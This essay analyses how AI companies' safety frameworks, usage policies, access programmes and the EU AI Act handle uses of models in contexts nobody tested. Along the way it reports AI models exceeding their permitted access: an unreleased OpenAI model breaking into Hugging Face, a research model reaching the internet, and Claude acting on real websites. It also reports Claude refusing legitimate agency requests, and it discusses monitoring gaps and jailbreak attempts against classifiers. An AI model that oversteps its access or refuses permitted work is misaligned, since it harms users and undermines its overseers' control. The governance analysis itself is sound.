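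Oddly, this condition means the rule can apply to a change in one model but not to the same change in another. OpenAI says a safeguards report might include, among others, the argument that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm because the system's design gives it no channel through which to act. That argument may be sound for a text-only chatbot but fail once the chatbot gets a browser. If the model is at the High level and OpenAI relied on this argument, adding the browser makes the report out of date, so the rule applies. If the model is below High, there may be no safeguards report, in which case OpenAI can add the browser.

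On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets new laws in California and the EU, and stated that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will carry out a new risk assessment and update its report on the model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its basis for accepting the risks. One example in the document is that the model's use, or its integration into OpenAI's systems, materially increases risk. A new tool can therefore count even if the model is no more capable than before.

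This approach has two weaknesses. OpenAI does not commit to delaying the integration until it has finished the assessment. The trigger is also partly circular, because OpenAI has to assess whether a use has raised the risk only if it already has grounds to think so. OpenAI also checks every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. This check is therefore least likely to help when only the context has changed.

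A less prominent provision in OpenAI's framework may be more useful. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it records its justification, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. If the chatbot's record had said "the model cannot make payments," giving it a payment card would be an obvious reason to review the decision. Srivastava's proposal to tie each piece of evidence to an exact configuration would do the same thing more thoroughly.

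On August 18, 2026, after one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it was revising its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company thinks the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promises a version that better reflects future models and "the environments in which they operate". This suggests more attention to context, but OpenAI did not say whether it would keep the rule on changed deployment conditions, and no replacement text seems to have appeared.

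OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI would like this documentation to become a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind that the aviation and nuclear power industries use, but calls this an aspiration for now.

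OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment to staff, and external deployment. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next, so a change of context can trigger a review even if the model has not changed. This works for big steps, but adding a payment card to a product already on sale would not trigger this review, because the model stays in the same stage.

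One of OpenAI's own models is a similar case to the payment card. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. On September 29, it added an appendix to Astra's existing system card about "dots", which are always-on agents that run on Astra (OpenAI, 2026). These agents differ a good deal from a chat assistant in autonomy and task length, and OpenAI's experience with its long-running model had shown how much both can matter. OpenAI did document the new context, which is more than most developers of agents do, and it described the agents as built on existing model and agent capabilities.

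### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is built around critical capability levels. In the first version, from May 2024, the company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress, the same types of trigger that Anthropic used in 2025. Under the September 2025 version, a model that has reached one of the levels needs a safety case, which the company reviews before releasing the model externally. Google DeepMind extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployment for models that could greatly speed up AI research. Like Anthropic, it singles out use in its own research for special treatment.

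Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 sorts models by how much they would contribute to a catastrophic outcome. Meta would stop developing a model in the highest class, withhold one in the middle class until it had reduced the risk, and release the rest. Because Meta publishes its models' weights, it has little control after release over the tools that other people attach, which makes the release decision more important.

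### Default-permit below the threshold

Suppose the chatbot runs on a released model that is below every severe-risk threshold, and the company wants to add the payment card. Applied literally, the frameworks give these results:

| Framework | Does the card trigger a new assessment? | Must the card wait? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Only if the responsible officer orders one, or a capability or six-month trigger happens to be due | Not because of the card |
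| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | No; at most, the next Risk Report covers it | No |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Probably not, unless the card could bring the model to a threshold | Only if the rule applies |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Yes, if OpenAI has grounds to think it materially undermines the case for accepting severe risks | No stated duty to wait |
| OpenAI, stage reviews | No, because the model is already on release | No |
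| Google DeepMind (2025) | Not unless the model reaches a critical capability level | No |

For models below the thresholds, the frameworks permit untested uses by default in nearly every case. Most companies would still test the card carefully for commercial or legal reasons, but their policies on severe risks do not require it.

Above their capability thresholds, the older frameworks are roughly "default-deny", with a large qualification illustrated by OpenAI's model Astra. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt further development when a model reaches that level, until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not written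 that standard when it adopted the framework. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model did meet the threshold. Two days later, the company released Astra with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections.

General release came 27 days after the first public warning. The threshold did lead to paused work and new safeguards, and a short delay is not evidence that the safeguards were poor. But the company that wanted to release the model also wrote the standard and decided whether it had met it. In April 2025, the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already objected that the sections on safeguards did not specify how much assurance OpenAI needed, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

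Anthropic's current policy fits the pattern less well. For most thresholds, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve particular protections and to publish its reasoning, but it makes no general promise to stop. Its rule above the thresholds is now better described as permission with a duty to explain. Anthropic does promise to delay development and deployment if it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In that case, it would need a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk. The leading companies are close to one another, so Anthropic seems unlikely to have such evidence often.

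### When companies cut off the internet

In the second half of 2026, both companies removed live internet access to stop some uses because of their context.

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored more limited code execution, then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could safely resume. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed changes first. On August 18, a significant number of Astra's workloads were still waiting to move to more secure environments, and OpenAI was moving its safety and alignment work first.

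This is an almost pure case of default-deny. Each run stayed off until someone had cleared it, so harmless runs had to wait along with dangerous ones. OpenAI reports that meeting the new security standards involved "great cost and delays to frontier research". It now requires monitoring for its more capable models in training and evaluations with tools, and this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

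OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model had gained limited internet access. By November it had made the restriction permanent for frontier training. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, training environments have no internet connection, work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites.

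These decisions depended on what the models could access. A model that could work offline had the same capabilities as it did online, but only its online use had to stop. The decisions are therefore good examples of a rule based on access, which the frameworks mostly lack. However, both companies acted after something had gone wrong, and they restricted their own training and testing, where delays mostly affect the companies themselves. Customers could still use released models to browse the web. Treating research models and released models differently may be justified, because research models often run without the safeguards of a finished product and may never have had a full safety test.

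The withdrawals also mean that if a company tests a model offline and then sells it with a live browser, live browsing is an untested context for every customer. Realistic imitations of websites can reduce this problem but do not remove it, as the forecasting errors of Williams and colleagues showed. A company that keeps its evaluations offline for good reasons ought to be more cautious about the first weeks of live use, but the frameworks do not require this. OpenAI has acknowledged that test conditions "will never perfectly match" those of actual use.

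### Outside reviews of Anthropic's clearances

Anthropic relies heavily on published risk assessments, and METR has reviewed several of them. In 2025 Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic also argued that this assessment applied to future models within a specified scope. The assessment therefore clears models that nobody has built yet, and its reliability for those models depends on how well the scope is described.

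Outside reviewers can see more than the public can. METR (2026) had an unredacted copy of the February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 for its review. During the review, Anthropic gave METR a revised version, and METR expected the company to change the public report to match.

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 covered its models as of July 15, before it released Claude Opus 5. The company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", but said the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". METR published its assessment of that part of the report on October 20, 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low.

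METR agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's report mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

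If the models are safe mostly because they cannot yet do serious damage, the August clearance becomes less reliable as they improve, and it offers little reassurance about a use that gives a model more opportunity to do harm. Someone who read only the public report would probably have trusted the monitoring too much. Anthropic commits to a full outside review only when a report both covers models that have crossed its threshold for automating AI research and omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has oversight powers, can also request a review, and that review may be private.

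### Does limited capability make every context safe?

The companies have a serious argument for concentrating on capability. No one can test thousands of combinations of users, tools and tasks. But if a model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon even with the best available tools and its refusals removed, it cannot do so in a school, a bank or a browser either. One demanding test of the model at its most dangerous would therefore cover every context. OpenAI designs its capability tests with this in mind, using the strongest settings, the best software it has for getting results out of the model, and a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds.

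In 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had until then made it confident that they were safe to deploy, with respect to the risks in its framework. This was reasonable particularly for weapons knowledge, because most of the danger lies in what the model can explain, and it can explain as much in a plain chat window as anywhere else.

The argument depends on finding the model's real maximum. Let A be the greatest dangerous ability that anyone could get out of the model, Â the ability that the test found, and T the threshold. The company needs A to be below T, but it has only measured Â, which is usually less than A. The clearance holds if

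A − Â < T − Â,

that is, if the ability the test missed is smaller than the margin that the test left. Suppose the threshold is a score of 50 on some scale and the model scores 30. If new tools could add 15 points, the clearance survives, and if they could add 25, it fails. OpenAI accepts the premise, and regards any single test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. In its 2025 policy Anthropic tried to leave a margin for improvements that would become widely available, unless they were surprising ones. Neither company can know how large the margin has to be, because that depends on tools that do not exist yet.

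Companies can also underestimate a model's capability and then leave out the monitoring that would have revealed the mistake. OpenAI was not monitoring the model when it broke into Hugging Face. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the uses it thought most dangerous, mainly internal deployments and frontier training runs, and had not applied it to every run that used tools.

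Even a correct measurement of capability gives only an upper limit on what a model could do, but in most contexts people want to know what it will do. OpenAI draws the same distinction when explaining why it simulates deployments before a release. If a model needs both the ability and the opportunity to cause a certain harm, a company can rely on the lack of either. Anthropic applies this idea in its threshold for misaligned systems, which depends on access and reliance as well as ability. Once a model has the ability, its safety depends on its behaviour, its access and the safeguards around it, all of which can change with the context.

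OpenAI says Astra has the dangerous ability in cybersecurity, so the company can no longer argue that a new context is safe because the model is too weak. It has to argue that the safeguards work there. A rule written for models below the capability thresholds therefore gives the least guidance for the most capable models, where a change of tools matters most.

The frameworks also leave out most of what could go wrong with the payment card. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. At $200 per mistaken purchase, the chatbot would have to make a billion of them to cause $200 billion in losses. The Frontier Governance Framework has a lower threshold of $1 billion from a single incident, but reaching it would still take five million mistaken purchases. A company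 could follow its framework fully and still sell a product that regularly empties its customers' bank accounts. The companies would reply, fairly, that they wrote these documents for catastrophes. Anthropic states that its policy is only one part of its approach to safety and that other documents, including its Usage Policy, cover other risks.

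## How do companies limit particular uses after release?

Mistaken purchases come under a company's usage policy instead, the part of its terms that lists what customers may not do with its models. Anthropic's updated *Usage Policy* took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, and OpenAI's updated *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on November 20. Both permit uses by default, including those that nobody has tested.

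OpenAI began much closer to default-deny. In 2021 it kept lists of applications it would almost always approve and applications it disallowed, and the disallowed ones included generators of tweets and Instagram posts. In October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval before launching an application, and two weeks later it stopped asking them to register applications. Since then it has monitored for violations. OpenAI's changelog gives no reason for the switch, though reviewing every application gets harder with each new developer, and the ban on tweet generators suggests that the old system blocked many harmless applications.

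OpenAI still requires prior approval in a few areas, including national security, intelligence and law enforcement. Each approval covers only the named partner, the named use and the agreed conditions. Mukundan and colleagues recommend roughly this kind of narrow clearance for medical software.

Both companies also attach conditions to some risky uses without forbidding them. The results differ more than the similar headings in the two documents suggest:

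| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any use the policy does not mention | Allowed | Allowed |
| Refusing someone a loan | A qualified person must review the decision, and the applicant must know AI was involved | A human must review it |
| Paying an insurance claim in full | No human review needed, where the law permits | A human must review it if the stakes are high |
| Steering a robot among pedestrians | A qualified person must be able to watch and stop it, and its safety limits must not depend on the model | No rule for robots as such, but human review of high-stakes actions |
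| Deciding whom the police investigate | Forbidden | Forbidden without OpenAI's approval |
| Honest campaigning for a candidate | Allowed | Forbidden |

Anthropic's rules for machines are the most useful of these for untested uses because they depend on the hazard. They apply if the equipment could, for example, strike someone, release a dangerous chemical or lock a person in. A customer may connect Claude to such equipment only if they meet the rules' conditions, even if nobody at Anthropic foresaw the use.

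Neither policy does much to limit the chatbot's use of a payment card, and neither company asks whether anyone has tested the system with one. Anthropic's high-risk list covers investment advice, tax advice and lending decisions, but not shopping. Its main rule for agents makes customers responsible for ensuring that the agents they build or deploy comply with the policy. OpenAI requires human review of transactions that materially affect a person's important interests, which probably includes paying the rent but not buying groceries.

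### Statements of what a model is not for

Developers can also list unsuitable uses in a model's documentation. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 that every model come with a "model card", a short document that includes the model's intended and out-of-scope uses. One of their example cards, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, lists detecting emotions as out of scope because the people who labelled the training pictures had judged only how the faces looked.

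Listing a use as out of scope shows users that it lacks evidence, but doesn't forbid it by itself. In the model card for Llama 3.1, Meta listed languages other than the eight it supported as out of scope, but allowed developers to adapt the model to other languages if they followed the licence and took responsibility for safety. This left developers to test those uses themselves.

A company can give an out-of-scope statement more force by putting it in a contract, where it may also change the company's legal duties. For example, Anthropic has described the uses its policy excludes as ones "for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready", and it can suspend a customer who ignores those exclusions.

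### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

A company can also set permissions by user. In a vetted-access programme, everyone gets the ordinary model, and approved users also get an ability that the company blocks for everyone else. In a limited release, only approved users get the model at all. Both are default-deny for anyone who hasn't applied. Anthropic used both in 2026.

On April 7, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company would give selected organisations access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, for defensive security work. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic feared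 that attackers would use the same ability. On Amazon's cloud service, only organisations on an allow-list could use the model, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

Anthropic had tested Mythos Preview's abilities and held the model back because it thought them dangerous. It lacked safeguards that it trusted for general use, and planned to try new ones first on a less capable model. Meanwhile, in early June, it extended access to about 150 more organisations, adding to the original 50 or so, which had by then found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

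The general release came on June 9, nine weeks after the limited one. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced one model under two names. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards on Mythos 5, which was for Glasswing partners. Everyone else got Fable 5, which came with classifiers, separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests. If a request concerned cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looked like an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead.

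Anthropic applied a real default-deny rule to biology. It had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. It was no longer certain that this was enough, so it sent most biology and chemistry requests to the older model and hoped to narrow the block later. The safeguards came into play in fewer than 5% of sessions overall, but a biologist would have met them in most of their work.

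In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that improved safeguards would intervene 85% less often on medical and biological questions, and that some users would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. If people were asking much the same questions as before, Anthropic had come to regard most of the earlier biology blocks as false alarms. It had warned of false alarms at launch and accepted them in order to release the model sooner.

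Vetted access has since become an ongoing arrangement. On October 6, Anthropic opened a three-tier Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals can apply for models with fewer blocks. It moved the Glasswing partners into one of the tiers. Anthropic also has a similar programme for life scientists.

The US government briefly imposed a much stricter default. On June 12, three days after the release, it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the company understood the government's concern to be a way of bypassing the safeguards, and that the example it had reviewed turned up a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able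 to block unsafe releases through a fair legal process, but argued that the standard applied here would stop almost all new models. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

Anthropic's objection is sound, though limited. No developer can promise that nobody will ever bypass its safeguards, so a rule requiring that promise would forbid every release. Anthropic's argument that other models could find the same flaws is weaker support for the release as a whole, because Anthropic had restricted this class of model for being able to do more than the others.

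### The military and "all lawful uses"

In the Glasswing case, the developer decided which uses were too risky. Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department was partly about whether a developer should make that decision when the customer is a government.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the facts. The department had used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms for Claude Gov were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and agree to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the prohibitions on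 lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He did so under two laws, which is why two courts have ruled on the matter.

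On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had no evidence that it would sabotage its own model. She struck down one designation and blocked the wider bans. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority considered the designation reasonable given Anthropic's refusal and rejected the claim of retaliation.

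The second designation therefore still stands. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On November 20, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* The outcome may now make little practical difference to the department. It had planned to finish removing Anthropic's products by September 30, as Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* reported, and Judge Lin's ruling left it free to choose other suppliers.

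Anthropic gave different reasons for its two exclusions. Chief executive Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mistakes could be grave. Better models and tests could in principle remove that objection. On surveillance, he argued partly that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended, but also that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Testing Claude cannot settle what the law ought to allow, so only the weapons exclusion is mainly about reliability.

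The department's main reason was that it wanted authority over its own operations, and Hegseth said no supplier would hold a veto over them. A senior official, Emil Michael, also recalled Anthropic's leaders saying at a meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its two limits. Having to call would be impractical during a battle, whether or not the limits are justified. The appeals court majority took seriously the risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

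According to the record before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, once Anthropic has supplied a Claude Gov model, it cannot see the department's prompts, change the model or turn it off. This weakens part of that worry. But a model can still refuse a request because of its training, without any action by the company. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The department could test a model for unexpected refusals before relying on it.

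Both sides wanted to permit nearly every use by default. They disagreed about lawful uses that the developer considers unreliable. Anthropic's terms forbid such a use until Anthropic decides to allow it, while the "all lawful uses" terms allow it unless the department decides against it. Anthropic knows better than the department how its models tend to fail, but the department knows better how it will use them, and it runs its own evaluations before approving a model for operations.

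The department has the stronger claim to make the final decision about a military operation, since it answers to an elected government. But its authority to decide isn't evidence that the model works. According to the court, the department's evaluators give a model prompts that imitate real applications and compare its answers with those of people and other models. Such tests provide fairly little evidence about how a model would perform in a weapon that acts by itself, for the same reason that chatbot tests provided little evidence about browser agents. A sensible contract might let the department decide but require it to test the model in the actual role first. Nothing in the court's account suggests that either side proposed this.

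OpenAI's November 2026 policy sets similar limits. The company supports national security work that it has approved, but requires human judgment over the use of force and restricts mass domestic surveillance with its tools. The question of who sets the default will therefore probably come up again with other suppliers.

### What a company can enforce

Claude Gov shows that a contract alone can do little to limit use. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing its two exclusions. The software records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores, so it might never find out if the department broke the terms. If it did find out, it could go to court or withhold the next model, but the department would still have the current one.

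A company has more ways to enforce its limits on ordinary customers, because the model runs where the company can monitor it. Anthropic can warn, slow down or suspend accounts it suspects of misuse. It now keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days so that its staff can find attacks spread over many requests. But some of its conditions are almost impossible to check this way. A draft diagnosis looks the same to Anthropic whether a doctor reviews it or it goes straight to the patient, so the rule about qualified review depends largely on customers' honesty.

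Account checks control who gets access, but they do less to control what approved users do afterwards. They also fail when a company can't tell who the user is. The order concerned only foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off everyone in June, presumably because it had no quick and reliable way to tell which users were foreign nationals. Resellers cause the same problem because the developer may see only the reseller's account. OpenAI now requires prior approval for services that give other people direct access to its models, and Anthropic forbids unauthorised resale.

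Technical blocks are the strongest of these limits because they don't depend on anyone keeping a promise. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to attack its classifiers. In more than 1,000 hours they found no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that removes all the safeguards. However, UK AISI made progress towards one in a short period of testing, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually succeed. It aims to make such attacks slow and expensive enough that its monitoring can catch them. Blocks work only where the danger is visible in the request or the action. A classifier can recognise an attempt to write malicious code much more easily than it can tell whether a login page belongs to the person testing it.

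Publishing a model's weights removes nearly all of these controls. The developer can no longer see requests, suspend accounts or make anyone run its classifiers, and users can retrain the model to stop refusing. A large company with a reputation to protect may still obey the licence. To stop anyone else, the developer has to act before publication, by removing dangerous material from the training data or keeping the weights private. It also can't withdraw the model later. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline on the day the government's order arrived, but Meta could not have done the same with Llama 3.1 because other people already had copies on their own computers.

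## What do AI laws presume about a use nobody assessed?

A company's usage policy binds only its own customers, and the company can rewrite it. A law can also place duties on a business that uses a general assistant for something the developer never tested. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has the most detailed rules for this. It bans a few uses, lists others as high-risk and allows them only under conditions, and leaves almost all other uses alone. The default for an untested use therefore depends on its category, which depends largely on what the supplier has written about its product.

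### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The Act distinguishes a provider, which supplies an AI system under its own name, from a deployer, which uses one under its own authority. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system is a deployer, but a pensioner who lets a chatbot order groceries is neither, because the definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a system's intended purpose as the use that its provider specifies, including the context and conditions of use. The provider may specify this in instructions, technical documents, sales materials or other public statements, so an advertisement can widen a purpose that the manual describes narrowly.

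The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as any use outside the intended purpose that could result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. This is wider than the everyday meaning of misuse and doesn't require any intent to harm. If a firm sells software for checking spelling and teachers predictably start marking essays with it, the Act counts that as misuse.

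Providers of high-risk systems have to assess the risks of such misuse and warn deployers about them. But according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can be high-risk under the Act's list of sensitive uses only if its intended purpose includes one of them, so predictable misuse is not enough. A provider of the spelling software would have no duty under these rules to study essay marking, however many teachers used the software for it.

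### The high-risk list

A system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is to be a regulated product, such as a machine, or a safety component of one, if the product already needs an outside assessment before sale. The second is to have an intended purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Only the uses named within each area count, and the Commission can add to them only through a formal procedure, so a dangerous use that nobody foresaw starts out as permitted.

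The Act's high-risk list includes a system that assesses whether the pensioner can afford a mortgage, but not the chatbot that can spend the pensioner's money with a payment card. The Act's bans on harmful manipulation and its rules on telling people that they are dealing with an AI still apply to the chatbot, as do consumer and data protection law. But the Act doesn't require the provider to get anyone's clearance before enabling the card.

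Some systems with a listed purpose can still fall outside the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives four grounds: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves something a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment, or prepares material for an assessment. None of these grounds applies if the system profiles people. The provider decides whether a system qualifies, but must record its reasons before sale and register the system in an EU database.

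Adding a person who approves each decision does not change a system's risk category. The Commission believes human involvement can't change a system's purpose, and the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. This is sensible because approval easily becomes a formality.

### Who does the clearing

The EU AI Act is default-deny for systems on its high-risk list. A provider can't sell one in the EU until it has completed a conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

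For most of the list, though, providers clear their own systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers in seven of the eight areas follow a procedure called internal control, with no outside body involved. In biometrics, a provider can use internal control only if it has fully applied official standards or specifications. AI in regulated products goes through the product's existing procedure.

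As in the company safety frameworks, the developer assesses its own system, but here legislators wrote the requirements, and national authorities can demand the documents and order a system off the market. These checks mostly come after the sale, so an optimistic provider may put a system into use well before an authority disagrees.

The assessment covers only a system's intended purpose, and the Act defines performance as the system's ability to achieve that purpose. Clearing a system to rank applicants for shop jobs therefore doesn't clear it to choose which employees to dismiss.

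### When a provider says its product is for everything

General assistants fit this scheme badly because their providers name hardly any specific uses. In paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines, published on May 19, 2026, the European Commission proposes a way to classify them.

To decide a system's intended purpose, the Commission starts from everything the provider has written, including its contracts, terms of service, usage policy and advertising. If these materials present the system as broadly applicable and don't consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose and the system as high-risk, particularly where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or positioning promote them. The provider has to describe any limits clearly,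 concretely and consistently in all its materials.

Under paragraph 12, a provider that advertises an assistant for any task and doesn't mention recruitment is legally treated as having intended it for recruitment. The law firm DLA Piper, in *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), describes this as effectively a presumption and warns that providers may find it hard to avoid. Many providers advertise uses in human resources, legal research and public administration, all of which overlap with the high-risk list.

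There is a good case for the presumption, because the provider chooses how widely to advertise and earns money from advertising widely. Without the rule, it could sell to recruiters and shift the legal duties onto them with one line of small print, even though the recruiters know far less about the model.

The legal basis is weaker. In paragraph 10 of the same draft, the Commission says intended use must be kept separate from foreseeable misuse, but in paragraph 12 it uses foreseeability to broaden the intended use. A provider could argue that it never "specified" a use it didn't mention. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

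There is also the practical objection that a provider that accepted the presumption would have to assess one assistant for exam marking, border control, credit scoring and every other listed use. Excluding all of these uses would be much easier, and many providers will probably do that.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's current policies allow lending decisions that a person reviews, but judging a person's creditworthiness is on the list of high-risk uses with or without that review. Read literally, paragraph 12 would therefore appear to make their general assistants high-risk systems, unless the companies exclude such uses for European customers in another document.

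The Commission took comments on the draft until July 23, 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission promised final guidelines by the end of the year. It does not seem to have published them by early December, so it is still unknown whether they will include paragraph 12.

### A firm that ranks job applicants

Suppose a firm has 300 applications for a job. It connects a general-purpose AI assistant to its applications inbox, tells it to score every CV, and interviews the 20 people with the highest scores. Nobody has tested the assistant for this use.

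The use itself is easy to classify. Annex III lists systems for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives the example of a tool that ranks candidates for recruiters. This tool is high-risk even though the recruiters can override it, because its scores are a primary input to their decision. A tool that only schedules interviews is exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task, and so is one that copies facts from CVs into a searchable database.

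Who has to do the assessment is less clear. Under Article 25 of the Act, a business that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes the provider of the resulting system. The firm would then have to carry out the conformity assessment itself, including checks on whether the assistant scores some groups unfairly. The assistant's vendor stops being the provider of that system but normally has to help. The European Commission's *Article 25* page, as amended in 2026, lists this help as technical documents, known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing.

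Article 25 applies in this way only if the assistant was not already high-risk. If paragraph 12 survives, the outcome therefore depends on what the vendor wrote:

| The vendor's materials | Who is the provider for ranking applicants? | What does the vendor owe? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "For any task", with no exclusions | The vendor | The conformity assessment |
| Terms exclude recruitment, but advertisements show it | The vendor | The conformity assessment |
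| Consistently limited to drafting text, with nothing about conversion to high-risk use | The firm | Documents, warnings and access for testing |
| Conversion to any high-risk use clearly ruled out everywhere | The firm | No duty to cooperate under the main rule |

Under the rule in the last row, a vendor that clearly rules out high-risk use owes the firm the least help, so a firm that ignores the exclusion has to test a model it may know little about. The exemption is fair to the vendor, which warned against the use, but it doesn't help the applicants, who are better off if whoever tests the model knows how it fails.

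Even then, the vendor may still have some duties. A separate paragraph of Article 25 requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on the information and help they will give, and it has no matching exemption. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, points out that nobody yet knows how the two rules interact. Supporters of the paper's series include Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow reading of these duties.

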